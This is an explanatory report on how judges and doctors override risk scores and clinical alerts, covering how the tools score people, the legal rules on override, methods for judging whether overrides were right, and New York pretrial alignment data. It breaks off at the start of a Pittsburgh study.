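# Human Overrides of Algorithmic Recommendations in Bail, Sentencing and Clinical Decisions

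## Risk scores, clinical alerts and the human's right to overrule them

Courts and hospitals now give many of their decision-makers computer advice about individual people. A judge deciding whether to hold someone before trial may receive a risk score, a number computed from recorded facts that estimates how likely a bad outcome is, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. A doctor ordering a drug may see an alert, a message in the electronic health record that warns about the order or the patient's condition. Both may overrule the advice. Defenders of these systems rely heavily on that power in their arguments, since a faulty tool does less harm if a competent person catches its errors. Researchers have used court files, hospital records and experiments to study whether people do catch them.

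### A bail hearing and a drug order

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, which took place on weekday afternoons in a courtroom attached to the jail. A commissioner (the county's title for the judge at this stage) typically saw 20 to 40 people in 90 to 150 minutes, spending three to seven minutes on each. The commissioner had the charges and the police affidavit on a desktop computer. In roughly half the cases, because the county was running a trial, the commissioner also had a printout with two scores from 1 to 6, a flag for violence and a recommendation. A prosecutor spoke about the charges and the person's record, and a public defender spoke about the person's home, family and work. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why they wanted something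 other than what the printout recommended. The commissioner then set either a signature bond, which let the person go without paying anything, or a cash bond, which kept in jail anyone who could not raise the money.

Suppose a hospital doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the patient may bleed. The ordering software checks the new drug against the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a table of known interactions and shows a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order, choose another drug or continue, often after picking a reason from a short menu. This takes seconds, and the doctor may have dismissed several such warnings that morning, some about drug pairs that rarely cause harm.

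### How the tools turn facts into advice

The scores on the Dane County printout came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA uses nine factors drawn from criminal history, current charge and age, and an assessor could calculate the scores by hand. For example, the published formula for the missed-court score gives one point for a charge pending at the time of the offence, one for any earlier conviction and one for a missed court date more than two years ago. One missed date within the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. The formula then converts the total, between 0 and 7, to the 1-to-6 scale. Someone with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed date has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which converts to a score of 4.

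The point values come from statistics on past defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI and judges in *Man and Machine* and report that the PSA's developers appear to have fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded the results to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial tool that Wisconsin uses, has a secret formula, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Most court tools use these older methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one in real use that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also found mixed evidence that such methods predict crime better, perhaps because age and a criminal record offer few complicated patterns to learn.

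Hospital tools cover a wider range. At one end, a drug-interaction alert usually involves no probability. It warns the doctor who orders drug B for a patient taking drug A. At the other end, models learn from past patients' vital signs and laboratory results, update through the day their estimate of a patient's risk of a condition such as sepsis, and send an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold.

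The predictive accuracy of pretrial tools is usually measured by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court or face a new arrest than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. Tools with this accuracy are useful for sorting large groups but leave many individual mistakes for a human to catch.

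These figures need careful reading because a new arrest is only a stand-in for a new crime, and nobody can observe what detained people would have done if a judge had released them (researchers call this the selective labels problem). Few validation studies check calibration, meaning whether the predicted outcome happens to about 10% of the people given a 10% forecast. Calibration matters a good deal when decisions depend on whether a forecast is above a cutoff.

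### Prediction and recommendation

A risk score is a prediction, and a recommendation is the action a tool proposes when its designers apply a cutoff or rule to that prediction. The choice of cutoff is a choice about values. Suppose that releasing a person who then offends does harm *R*, that detaining a person who would have behaved does harm *D*, and that nothing else matters. If the probability of misconduct is *p*, the expected harm is *pR* from release and (1 − *p*)*D* from detention, so detention does less expected harm whenever *p* is above *D*/(*D* + *R*). A cutoff of 20% treats a bad release as four times as harmful as a needless detention, and a cutoff of 50% treats them as equally harmful. Two counties with identical predictions could disagree about whom to detain because they weigh these harms differently.

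Dane County's system kept the prediction and the recommendation apart. The PSA's scoring is the same everywhere. A separate Decision Making Framework combines the scores with local policy, law and resources to produce the recommendation, and it can differ from one jurisdiction to the next. The commissioner who heard most of the cases told Greiner and colleagues that he looked closely at the score for missing court and at the missed dates behind it, but paid less attention to the recommendation. He suspected that it had come out of a debate about community standards. (He had a point, in that any cutoff has to come from somewhere other than the data.)

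An override is a human decision that differs from a recommendation the human saw. A harsh override detains someone the tool recommended releasing, and a lenient override releases someone it recommended detaining. In a hospital, a doctor overrides an alert by going ahead with the order. Any of these people may accept the tool's risk estimate and still override it. For example, a judge may agree that a defendant has a 25% chance of missing court but consider that risk tolerable.

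Researchers also report an alignment rate, the share of cases in which decision and recommendation match, whether or not the human looked at the recommendation. High alignment may mean that judges deferred to the recommendation or that they would have made the same decision without it. Automation bias is following machine advice when other available information shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is discounting machine advice even when one knows it to be more accurate than one's own judgment. The second term comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), whose experiments showed that people avoided a forecasting formula after seeing it err, even when they had also seen it outperform a human.

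### Broken legs

The classic argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed some twenty studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical ones, and in all but one the statistical forecasts did about as well or better. But Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the equation, so anyone who knows about the injury should disregard its prediction.

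Private information is what the human can see and the tool does not use. The PSA's backers wanted a tool that needed no interview, so it does not consider how long a defendant has lived in the county or whether they have a job to return to. The public defender's staff in Dane County tried to record both each morning. In another US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges could see details of the current charge and aggravating factors such as mental health status, neither of which the algorithm used. A doctor may likewise know that a patient on warfarin already has a blood test booked.

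Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts, and a judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, ε). *U* is what only the human sees, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise from things like a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. Overrides improve predictions only if the gain in accuracy from *U* exceeds the loss from ε.

Older comparisons of clinicians and formulas are not encouraging on this point. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average, with humans substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The humans did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which suggests that their disadvantage did not come from missing things, such as a plaster cast, that they could notice only by meeting the patient.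 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989) made the related point that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. People may also fail to use the information they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule with only two factors best fitted the choices of about three quarters of the participants.

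Another argument for discretion, besides private information, is that judges pursue aims that no risk score includes. Sentencing involves punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's bail law allows only as much cash bail as is needed to make the defendant return to court, so a judge who disregards a high risk score for new crime when setting the amount is following the statute.

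### The law, and who answers for the decision

For sentencing, the best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales, and the trial judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when ruling out probation. Loomis argued, among other things, that defendants have a right to an individualised sentence and a right to challenge the accuracy of the information the judge uses, which is difficult when COMPAS's formula is a trade secret.

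The justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use a risk score. A judge may consider the score, but it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and a judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. The justices also required any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to include warnings that the tool's maker keeps its weights secret, that no one had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant re-checking.

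The trial judge had explained that other factors supported the same conclusion, and later said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Outsiders can hardly verify such a claim. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, all else equal, a high score makes the minimum sentence much less likely.

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees it from device regulation. One condition, reproduced in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports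 that the FDA thinks clinicians may have no real chance of independent review when decisions are time-critical, but has left unclear which decisions count as time-critical. A "dismiss" button alone is therefore not enough to qualify software for the exemption, because the clinician also needs the reasons for a recommendation and time to weigh them.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" the output and stay aware of their own possible automation bias. The high-risk list includes tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and *Recital 61* adds that in courts "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". These oversight duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court tools and other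 stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems for public authorities that are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030.

Lawmakers also want someone to answer for the result. Wisconsin's appeal courts can find fault with a sentence if the judge gave no reasoned explanation for it, and a high score alone is a weak explanation. A doctor who signs an order answers for it to the patient and the licensing board. The danger is that the human becomes a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. It is fair to hold commissioners responsible for whether they overrule a tool well only if their hearings give them a real chance to do so, and hearings of three to seven minutes leave little time for it.

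### What a good filter has to do

A human who checks machine advice has to reject the wrong advice and accept the right advice. Doing only one of these is easy, since a judge can avoid every wrong recommendation by rejecting everything, or keep every right one by accepting everything.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 release-or-detain recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. A judge who overrides 30% of them at random corrects 60 wrong recommendations but reverses 240 right ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 380. A second judge, who rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, leaves 80 errors uncorrected and adds 40, for a total of 120. The second judge overrides about half as often and does far better because of greater selectivity, which is how much more often a person rejects wrong advice than right advice. When four in five recommendations are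 right, a judge has to reject the wrong ones at more than four times the rate of the right ones for overrides to reduce errors.

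## How to tell whether an override was right

Those sums were easy because the example stated which 200 recommendations were wrong. Court files don't list the wrong recommendations, and finding them in hospital records requires someone to read the chart and make a judgment. Override rates are much easier to get, but on their own they show very little about how well the human and the tool are working together, although people often read them as a sign of it.

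### What an override rate leaves out

A judge's decision can differ from a tool's recommendation even if the judge never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happened in Dane County, where clerks worked out the PSA recommendation even when the commissioner did not receive it. The commissioners' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where they did not see it, which is the baseline disagreement, and in about 25% of the cases where they did. The 25% alone does not show that the commissioners rejected a quarter of the advice, because some of those decisions would probably have differed from it anyway.

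The count also depends on what the researcher treats as an override. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. The software logged 200 as overridden. After reading the patients' records, the researchers raised the number to 355, because many doctors had withdrawn the flagged order and then re-entered it within 48 hours.

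Even a genuine override may reflect a different tolerance for risk rather than a different prediction. Suppose a judge agrees with the tool's ranking of defendants from safest to riskiest, but releases the safest 70% where the tool would release the safest 80%. The judge overrides the tool in one case in ten, always to detain, and only because the judge tolerates less risk. Data on misconduct cannot show whether that lower tolerance is right.

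An override reflects the judge's skill only when the judge ranks people differently from the tool, for instance by treating someone as safer than the score suggests because of a fact the tool lacks. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes one case in which the judge's extra information always leads to the right correction, and another in which the judge always draws the wrong inference from it and the tool would still disagree if it had the same facts. The override rate could be the same in both cases.

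### Comparing at equal release rates

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separate ranking from caution by making the tool exactly as lenient as the judge. They take the share of defendants a judge released and move the tool's cutoff until the tool would release the same share, whatever cutoff its designers chose. Then they compare pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends) among the people each would let go:

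difference = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the judge's release rate)

*M* is the percentage of released people who commit misconduct. A positive difference means the judge's departures made the decisions less accurate, since the tool could have released as many people with less misconduct. A negative difference means the judge chose better than the tool. The difference is zero for the judge in the last example, who agreed with the ranking but was stricter, and for a judge whose good and bad changes to the ranking cancelled out.

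The measure evaluates all of a judge's departures together, so it cannot show whether any single override was right. It also holds the release rate fixed, so it cannot show whether that rate was sensible. If the judges saw the scores before deciding, *M*(judge) describes judges who had the algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a tool that outperforms judges may still not improve their decisions when they receive it as advice.

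### The outcomes nobody sees

The data for half of the formula are usually missing. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 144 (18%) commit misconduct. The tool, set to the same release rate, would also release 800 people, though not all the same ones. The judge releases 710 of the tool's 800, and 110 of those commit misconduct. The judge detains the other 90, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

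If none of the 90 would have missed court or been arrested again, the tool's misconduct rate is 110/800, or 13.75%. If all of them would have, it is 200/800, or 25%. The judge's rate minus the tool's is therefore between −7 and +4.25 percentage points, and the data alone cannot show whether the judge or the tool did better.

The 710 people whom both the judge and the tool would release don't affect the comparison, which depends on two groups of 90. The judge released 90 people whom the tool would have detained, and 34 of them (144 − 110) committed misconduct. The judge also detained 90 people whom the tool would have released. The tool did better if fewer than 34 of them would have committed misconduct.

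Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, a "label" being a recorded outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it as a graduate student at a company that made very small loans. When the model was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed whether its caution was justified, but when it was more generous, no loan was made and so there was no record. Courts likewise have an outcome to check only when an override is lenient. In a hospital, a doctor who heeds a warning and cancels a drug never learns whether the patient would have bled on it.

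The judge may have detained the 90 people because of information the tool lacked, such as something in the police affidavit. Their misconduct rate could therefore be higher than the 15.5% among the 710 people whom the tool also recommended releasing and the judge released. Assuming the two rates are equal would make the tool's rate appear 2.5 points lower than the judge's. But if 45 of the 90 would have committed misconduct, the tool's true rate is 19.4%, which is 1.4 points higher than the judge's. The assumption understates the tool's rate by 3.9 points in this example, and it favours the tool whenever judges have good private reasons for detaining people. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns more generally that ignoring such private information gives misleading evaluations of risk tools.

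*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all the other ways of filling in missing outcomes also depend on assumptions nobody can verify. One approach, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) attributes to Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, is to record a bad outcome for anyone whom several decision-makers consistently turn down. That may be reasonable for training a model, but it is a poor way to judge overrides because it assumes that humans are right when they agree.

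### Using strict and lenient judges

Many courts give cases to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants. Researchers have used this to estimate some of the missing outcomes.

One method, called contraction, appears in Lakkaraju's work and in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), the New York City bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The researchers start from the lenient judge's 900 and let the tool detain the 100 it rates riskiest. The remaining 800 were all actually released, so their outcomes are on record and can be compared with those of the strict judge's 800. The method needs judges whose release rates differ a good deal. In New York, the rates of the strictest and most lenient fifths of judges were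 nearly 25 points apart, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan. Contraction tests a tool that detains more people after a lenient judge has decided, so it cannot test one that would release people whom even lenient judges detain.

Angelova and colleagues go further by extrapolating. They take only the defendants whose scores fall at or below some cutoff, and for each judge they plot the share of this group the judge released and the share of those released who committed misconduct. If judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, a straight line through the points reaches 14% at full release, where every defendant's outcome would be observed. The 14% estimates the misconduct rate if everyone at or below the cutoff had been released, which is the tool's misconduct rate at that cutoff. Repeating this at many cutoffs gives the tool's rate for every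 judge's level of leniency.

Extrapolation replaces a range like 13.75% to 25% with one number, but it relies on the fitted line where there are few or no data points. In the mid-Atlantic city studied, the estimated misconduct rate among people the tool would release was 13.8% with a straight line and 12.8% with a more flexible one. The estimates are close because some judges there released more than 95% of all defendants, so the lines didn't have to extend far past the data. The method would be much less reliable in a court where no judge released more than 60%.

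Research that relies on random assignment to judges usually assumes that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would, and some others. That amounts to assuming that all judges are equally good at spotting risk, which a study of overrides should leave open. Extrapolation has the advantage of not needing this assumption, though it does assume that judges try to release people in order of risk, lowest first.

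### Withholding the advice at random

Neither method shows what judges would have done without the tool, so researchers need cases in which the judge did not have it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Dane County created such cases. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the commissioner received the tool's printout only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

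The design gets around selective labels by subtraction. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without advice, the commissioner releases 750 people, of whom 150 commit misconduct. With advice, the commissioner releases 760, of whom 140 do. Let *T* be the number in each group who would commit misconduct if released. Nobody knows *T*, but random allocation makes it about the same in both groups. Without advice, *T* − 150 of the 250 people in jail would have committed misconduct, so the other 400 − *T* are detained needlessly. With advice, the same reasoning gives 380 − *T* needless detentions among 240 people. Subtracting one from the other removes *T* and shows that the advice prevented 20 needless detentions. It also prevented 10 releases that led to misconduct. The total number of needless detentions in each group remains unknown.

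Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this in general, provided that the advice affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That condition would fail if a commissioner frightened defendants into turning up by telling them they had a high score. The proof also assumes that one case does not affect another. This is harder to guarantee when the same commissioner hears both groups, since habits learned from the printouts may carry over to cases without them and make the advice look less influential than it is.

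A trial of this kind has no group in which the tool decides alone, so it can only give bounds on how the tool would do by itself. D’Amour shows what determines their width. When the data come from a single group, the range for the gap in harm between human and tool has a width of

(1 + *ℓ*) × share of cases the human detained and the tool would release

where *ℓ* is the harm of a needless detention divided by the harm of a bad release (*D*/*R* in the earlier notation). In the example of the 90 unknown defendants this share is 9%. With *ℓ* = 1 the width is 18 percentage points, running from 6.8 points in the tool's favour to 11.2 in the judge's. Each of the 90 counts twice because detaining them was either the judge's mistake or the tool's success in avoiding one, and the reverse if they would have misbehaved. Using both halves of a trial narrows the range, since each half reveals outcomes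 that the other may hide.

Such bounds are much more useful in some cases than in others. In Dane County they were tight enough to suggest that the PSA alone would do worse than the commissioner on missed court dates and violent crime. In the mid-Atlantic city, the simplest bounds put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%, while the extrapolation put it at 90%. A reader who distrusts the extrapolation therefore learns almost nothing about that share.

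### Reading the charts

Hospital researchers often avoid the missing-outcome problem by asking experts whether the decision was sensible when the doctor made it. They call an override appropriate if reviewers later judge that the clinician was right to dismiss the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes how teams of doctors, pharmacists and nurses write criteria for each type of alert. For a dose warning, a team might accept an override if the doctor planned to monitor the patient or if the patient had already tolerated the drug.

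In the Seoul study, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked details such as the patient's age, weight and laboratory results. They graded the alert and the doctor's response separately, so they could distinguish doctors who ignored a useless alert from those who ignored a useful one. Reviewers can also grade alerts that doctors obeyed, for which a study of patient outcomes would have no comparison.

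The weakness of chart review is that its standard is an opinion. The Seoul reviewers agreed only moderately about whether an alert suited the patient and less well about whether the doctor had responded properly. Their kappa scores were 0.47 and 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion, which produces a single verdict without making it more certain. A chart may also omit what the patient said at the bedside, so reviewers can miss the private information that justified an override. An override they approve of may still harm the patient.

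### Aims the score leaves out

The comparisons of judges with tools above count only misconduct. This can lead to what Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted payoff bias, an error that arises when decision-makers care about things the predicted outcome does not capture. A judge might release a 19-year-old with a 30% risk of misconduct, because jail would end an apprenticeship, and detain a 40-year-old with a 25% risk. In a comparison at equal release rates, the judge will look worse than the tool, even if the judge knew both risks exactly. Likewise, a doctor may override a warning about a high dose of morphine because a dying patient has asked for relief above all else. Such overrides can be defensible decisions even when they are bad predictions or not predictions at all.

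The strength of the defence depends on what the law allows. Since sentencing judges also weigh blame and remorse, a sentence that ignores a low risk score is weak evidence of an error. Bail law is usually narrower. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues argue that a judge there who does worse than the tool has fallen short of the legal mandate, even if the reason is something other than poor prediction.

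Researchers can test some of these explanations. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether their algorithm also beat New York's judges on violence and racial disparities, in case the judges cared more about those than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool separately within groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. If a judge is simply more lenient with young people, the young should have a higher release rate, but the judge should still rank 19-year-olds by risk. That leniency can't explain why a judge does badly within every age group. These tests can't rule out mercy for a reason that nobody wrote down, so it would be unwise to accept "the judge had other aims" as an explanation for every result.

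### Arrests and crimes

The recorded outcome may be wrong. Courts record missed dates directly, but most studies use arrests to measure new crimes, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the relationship between offending and arrest is not random. Suppose 20% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are then 10% and 5%. A tool trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier, perhaps because they have longer arrest records. A judge who knows that the police arrest offenders at different rates may treat the two groups alike. If researchers compare the judge and the tool using new arrests, the tool will look more accurate, even though the judge was right that both groups commit crimes at the same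 rate.

Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest relying on serious offences, where officers have less discretion about whether to make an arrest, or on convictions. Either choice reduces the distortion but leaves fewer events to count, which makes it harder to tell whether a judge's good results reflect skill or luck.

### Right advice, wrong advice

With a way of deciding whether advice was right, it becomes possible to measure how well people filter it. The judge from the earlier example, who rejected 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, produces this table:

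| | Followed | Overridden | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (800) | 760 | 40 | 5% |
| Advice wrong (200) | 80 | 120 | 60% |

Selectivity is the difference between the two figures in the last column, here 60% − 5% = 55 percentage points. The judge who overrode 30% of recommendations at random has a selectivity of zero. Researchers often call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

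Even when people override wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice, most of their overrides may be mistakes. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials. Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a selectivity of 11 points. Because right advice was three times as common, more than two thirds of their overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

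People can also appear selective without paying any attention to the advice. A doctor who would have diagnosed a fracture unaided will seem to have rejected a computer's wrong reading even if she never looked at it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles this by looking only at cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's and measuring how often the person switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. For studies that collected no first answer, it uses a control group that had no advice to estimate how often people switched.

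Experimenters can fill in every cell of the table because they know the correct answers. But they usually give participants only the recorded facts the tool has, which removes the unusual facts, or "broken legs", that might justify an override. Researchers using court files can see what defendants did after a judge followed a recommendation to release or overrode one to detain. They have to leave the other two cases blank, because a defendant is in jail when the judge follows a recommendation to detain or overrides one to release.

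Even a full table can mislead if it scores advice by what happened afterwards. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 25% chance of misconduct, and a county considers a bad release four times as harmful as a needless detention. That puts its cutoff for detention at 20%, so the tool recommends detaining all 100. In hindsight, 75 of those recommendations are wrong. A judge who overrides all of them will be right 75 times, but the 25 bad releases do as much harm as 100 needless detentions, while detaining everyone would have caused only 75.

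## Court records: how often judges depart from pretrial recommendations, and why

Many court files record both the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision, though they rarely show whether the recommendation was right. Researchers can use these records to calculate alignment rates, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, for a city, a type of charge or a single judge. Published rates range from under a third to over four fifths. In most places studied, judges who depart from the recommendations are stricter than the tool recommends. The exception is a county in the southeastern United States where the recommendations were already unusually strict.

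### New York City

Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. An arraignment is the first hearing, at which the judge decides how the person will await trial. Before the hearing, staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interview the person, check their criminal record and calculate a score from 0 to 25, with higher scores meaning a better chance of returning to court. The judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer then receive one of three recommendations: release without conditions (release on recognizance), consider all options, or do not release without conditions. Instead of releasing someone without conditions, the judge can order supervised release, bail or detention.

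The tool predicts only whether someone will attend every court date. This fits New York law, which lets judges set bail to get a person back to court but not because they think the person is dangerous. The tool is also accurate for its kind, with an AUC of 0.796 in the latest check, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 in the review of six pretrial tools.

The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of people, and judges granted it to 63%. Most of the disagreement was about felonies:

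| Most serious charge | Share the tool recommended for release without conditions | How often judges followed that advice | How often judges followed advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In every 1,000 violent felony cases, the tool recommended release without conditions in 790, and judges chose something stricter in about 550 of those. In the other 210 cases, judges were more lenient than the tool recommended in at most eight. Not all of the 550 people stayed in jail, because those on supervised release and those who could pay bail went home. But judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of the violent felony cases where the tool had recommended release without conditions.

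The tool's designers had expected judges to be warier about violent charges. Within the 12 to 18 score range, a person facing a violent felony charge needs a higher score to get the more lenient recommendation. Yet people facing violent felony charges in New York are more likely than others to return to court. Among people who were recommended for release without conditions and were released before trial, 90% attended every court date, as did 92% of those charged with violent felonies. Judges still granted release without conditions to only 39% of people who faced a violent felony charge and had a perfect score of 25.

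The disagreement is sharpest in gun cases. Judges followed the lenient recommendation in 48% of violent felony cases involving assault, but in only 11% of those involving firearms or other weapons. Their concern is probably not missed court dates, since a separate study of 2022 arraignments found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to attend court. The statute gives judges some legal basis for weighing other concerns. It lists factors that every judge must consider, and amendments in 2022 extended three of them to all cases, including a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Goh and colleagues think that decisions based on factors unrelated to court attendance conflict with the law's stated purpose, but they acknowledge that the law is ambiguous.

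They also say the low alignment leads to excessive supervision and jail. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because the attendance figures cover only people who were released. Judges may have detained the people least likely to attend for reasons the score missed, and bail or supervision may have helped some of the others attend. Information missing from the score probably explains some of the departures. To explain all of them, though, it would have to apply to seven in ten of the people facing violent charges whom the tool recommended for release, but only one in six of those facing misdemeanour charges, which is hard to believe.

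### Race, criminal records and housing

The recommendations hardly varied by race. In violent felony cases the tool recommended release without conditions for 78% of Black people, 78% of Hispanic people and 77% of white people. Judges followed that advice for 26% of the Black people, 32% of the Hispanic people and 43% of the white people. They set bail for 44%, 39% and 29% of these groups, respectively.

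The gap between Black and white people shrinks from 17 percentage points to 9 when Goh and colleagues control for charge, criminal history, housing, borough and other recorded facts, and the gap in bail shrinks from 15 points to 6. The remaining gaps may reflect racial bias or facts missing from the data, which gave only broad types of charge and not the specific offence.

Goh and colleagues attribute part of the racial gap to double counting. Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release when the person had missed court before, had a recent conviction or had another case pending. People with no current address were about half as likely to get the recommended release as people who had spent three years or more at their last two addresses. The score already includes criminal history and housing, so a judge who holds them against someone again counts them twice. Because these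 factors are unevenly distributed across racial groups, this widens the racial gap even if no judge mentions race.

Judges may be counting warrants and convictions twice, but they may also just be more cautious than the tool. If a judge ranks people exactly as the tool does but requires a score of 24 when the tool's cutoff is 19, the people this judge turns down will mostly have warrants and convictions, because those lower the score. New York judges do become stricter as the score falls, even among people the tool recommends for release. In violent felony cases, they released 39% of those with 25 points, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. The regressions include warrants and convictions but not the score itself, so they cannot distinguish double counting from caution, and either would produce the racial gap. The charge is a clearer case of judges and the tool ranking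 people differently, since judges treat a violent charge as a bad sign even though it is associated with better court attendance.

### The boroughs, and whether anyone read the score

All five boroughs use the same tool, but in nonviolent felony cases judges followed a recommendation to release 72% of the time in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn and between 39% and 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Even after controlling for other factors, judges were more likely to follow such a recommendation in the Bronx (by 11 percentage points) and Brooklyn (by 9) than in Staten Island. Agreement with the tool also changed over time in some boroughs. In Queens it fell between 2021 and 2023 from 50% to 40% for nonviolent felonies and from 38% to 27% for violent ones.

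For most charges, Bronx judges released more people than judges in the other boroughs, whatever the tool recommended, so their higher agreement with its release recommendations doesn't show that they trust it more. They were also the most likely to ignore the tool when it advised against release without conditions. They followed that advice in half of misdemeanour cases, while judges in the other boroughs followed it in 75% to 89%.

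Goh and colleagues caution repeatedly that although the agency delivers the assessment result, their data do not show whether judges consulted it. The 83% alignment in misdemeanour cases may have little to do with the tool, since judges released 78% of all misdemeanour defendants without conditions. The 30% alignment in violent felony cases could come from judges who considered the advice and rejected it, or from judges who decided based on the charge without looking at the score. These figures measure only alignment, and the data include no cases without advice from which to calculate a baseline rate of disagreement.

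### Pittsburgh's strict and lenient judges

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, examined differences between individual judges. It covered cases from 2017 to 2019 in Pittsburgh Municipal Court, according to *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, a summary by APPR, a US project that helps courts with pretrial reform. District judges or senior judges preside at the court, which handles 88% of the first hearings in Allegheny County.

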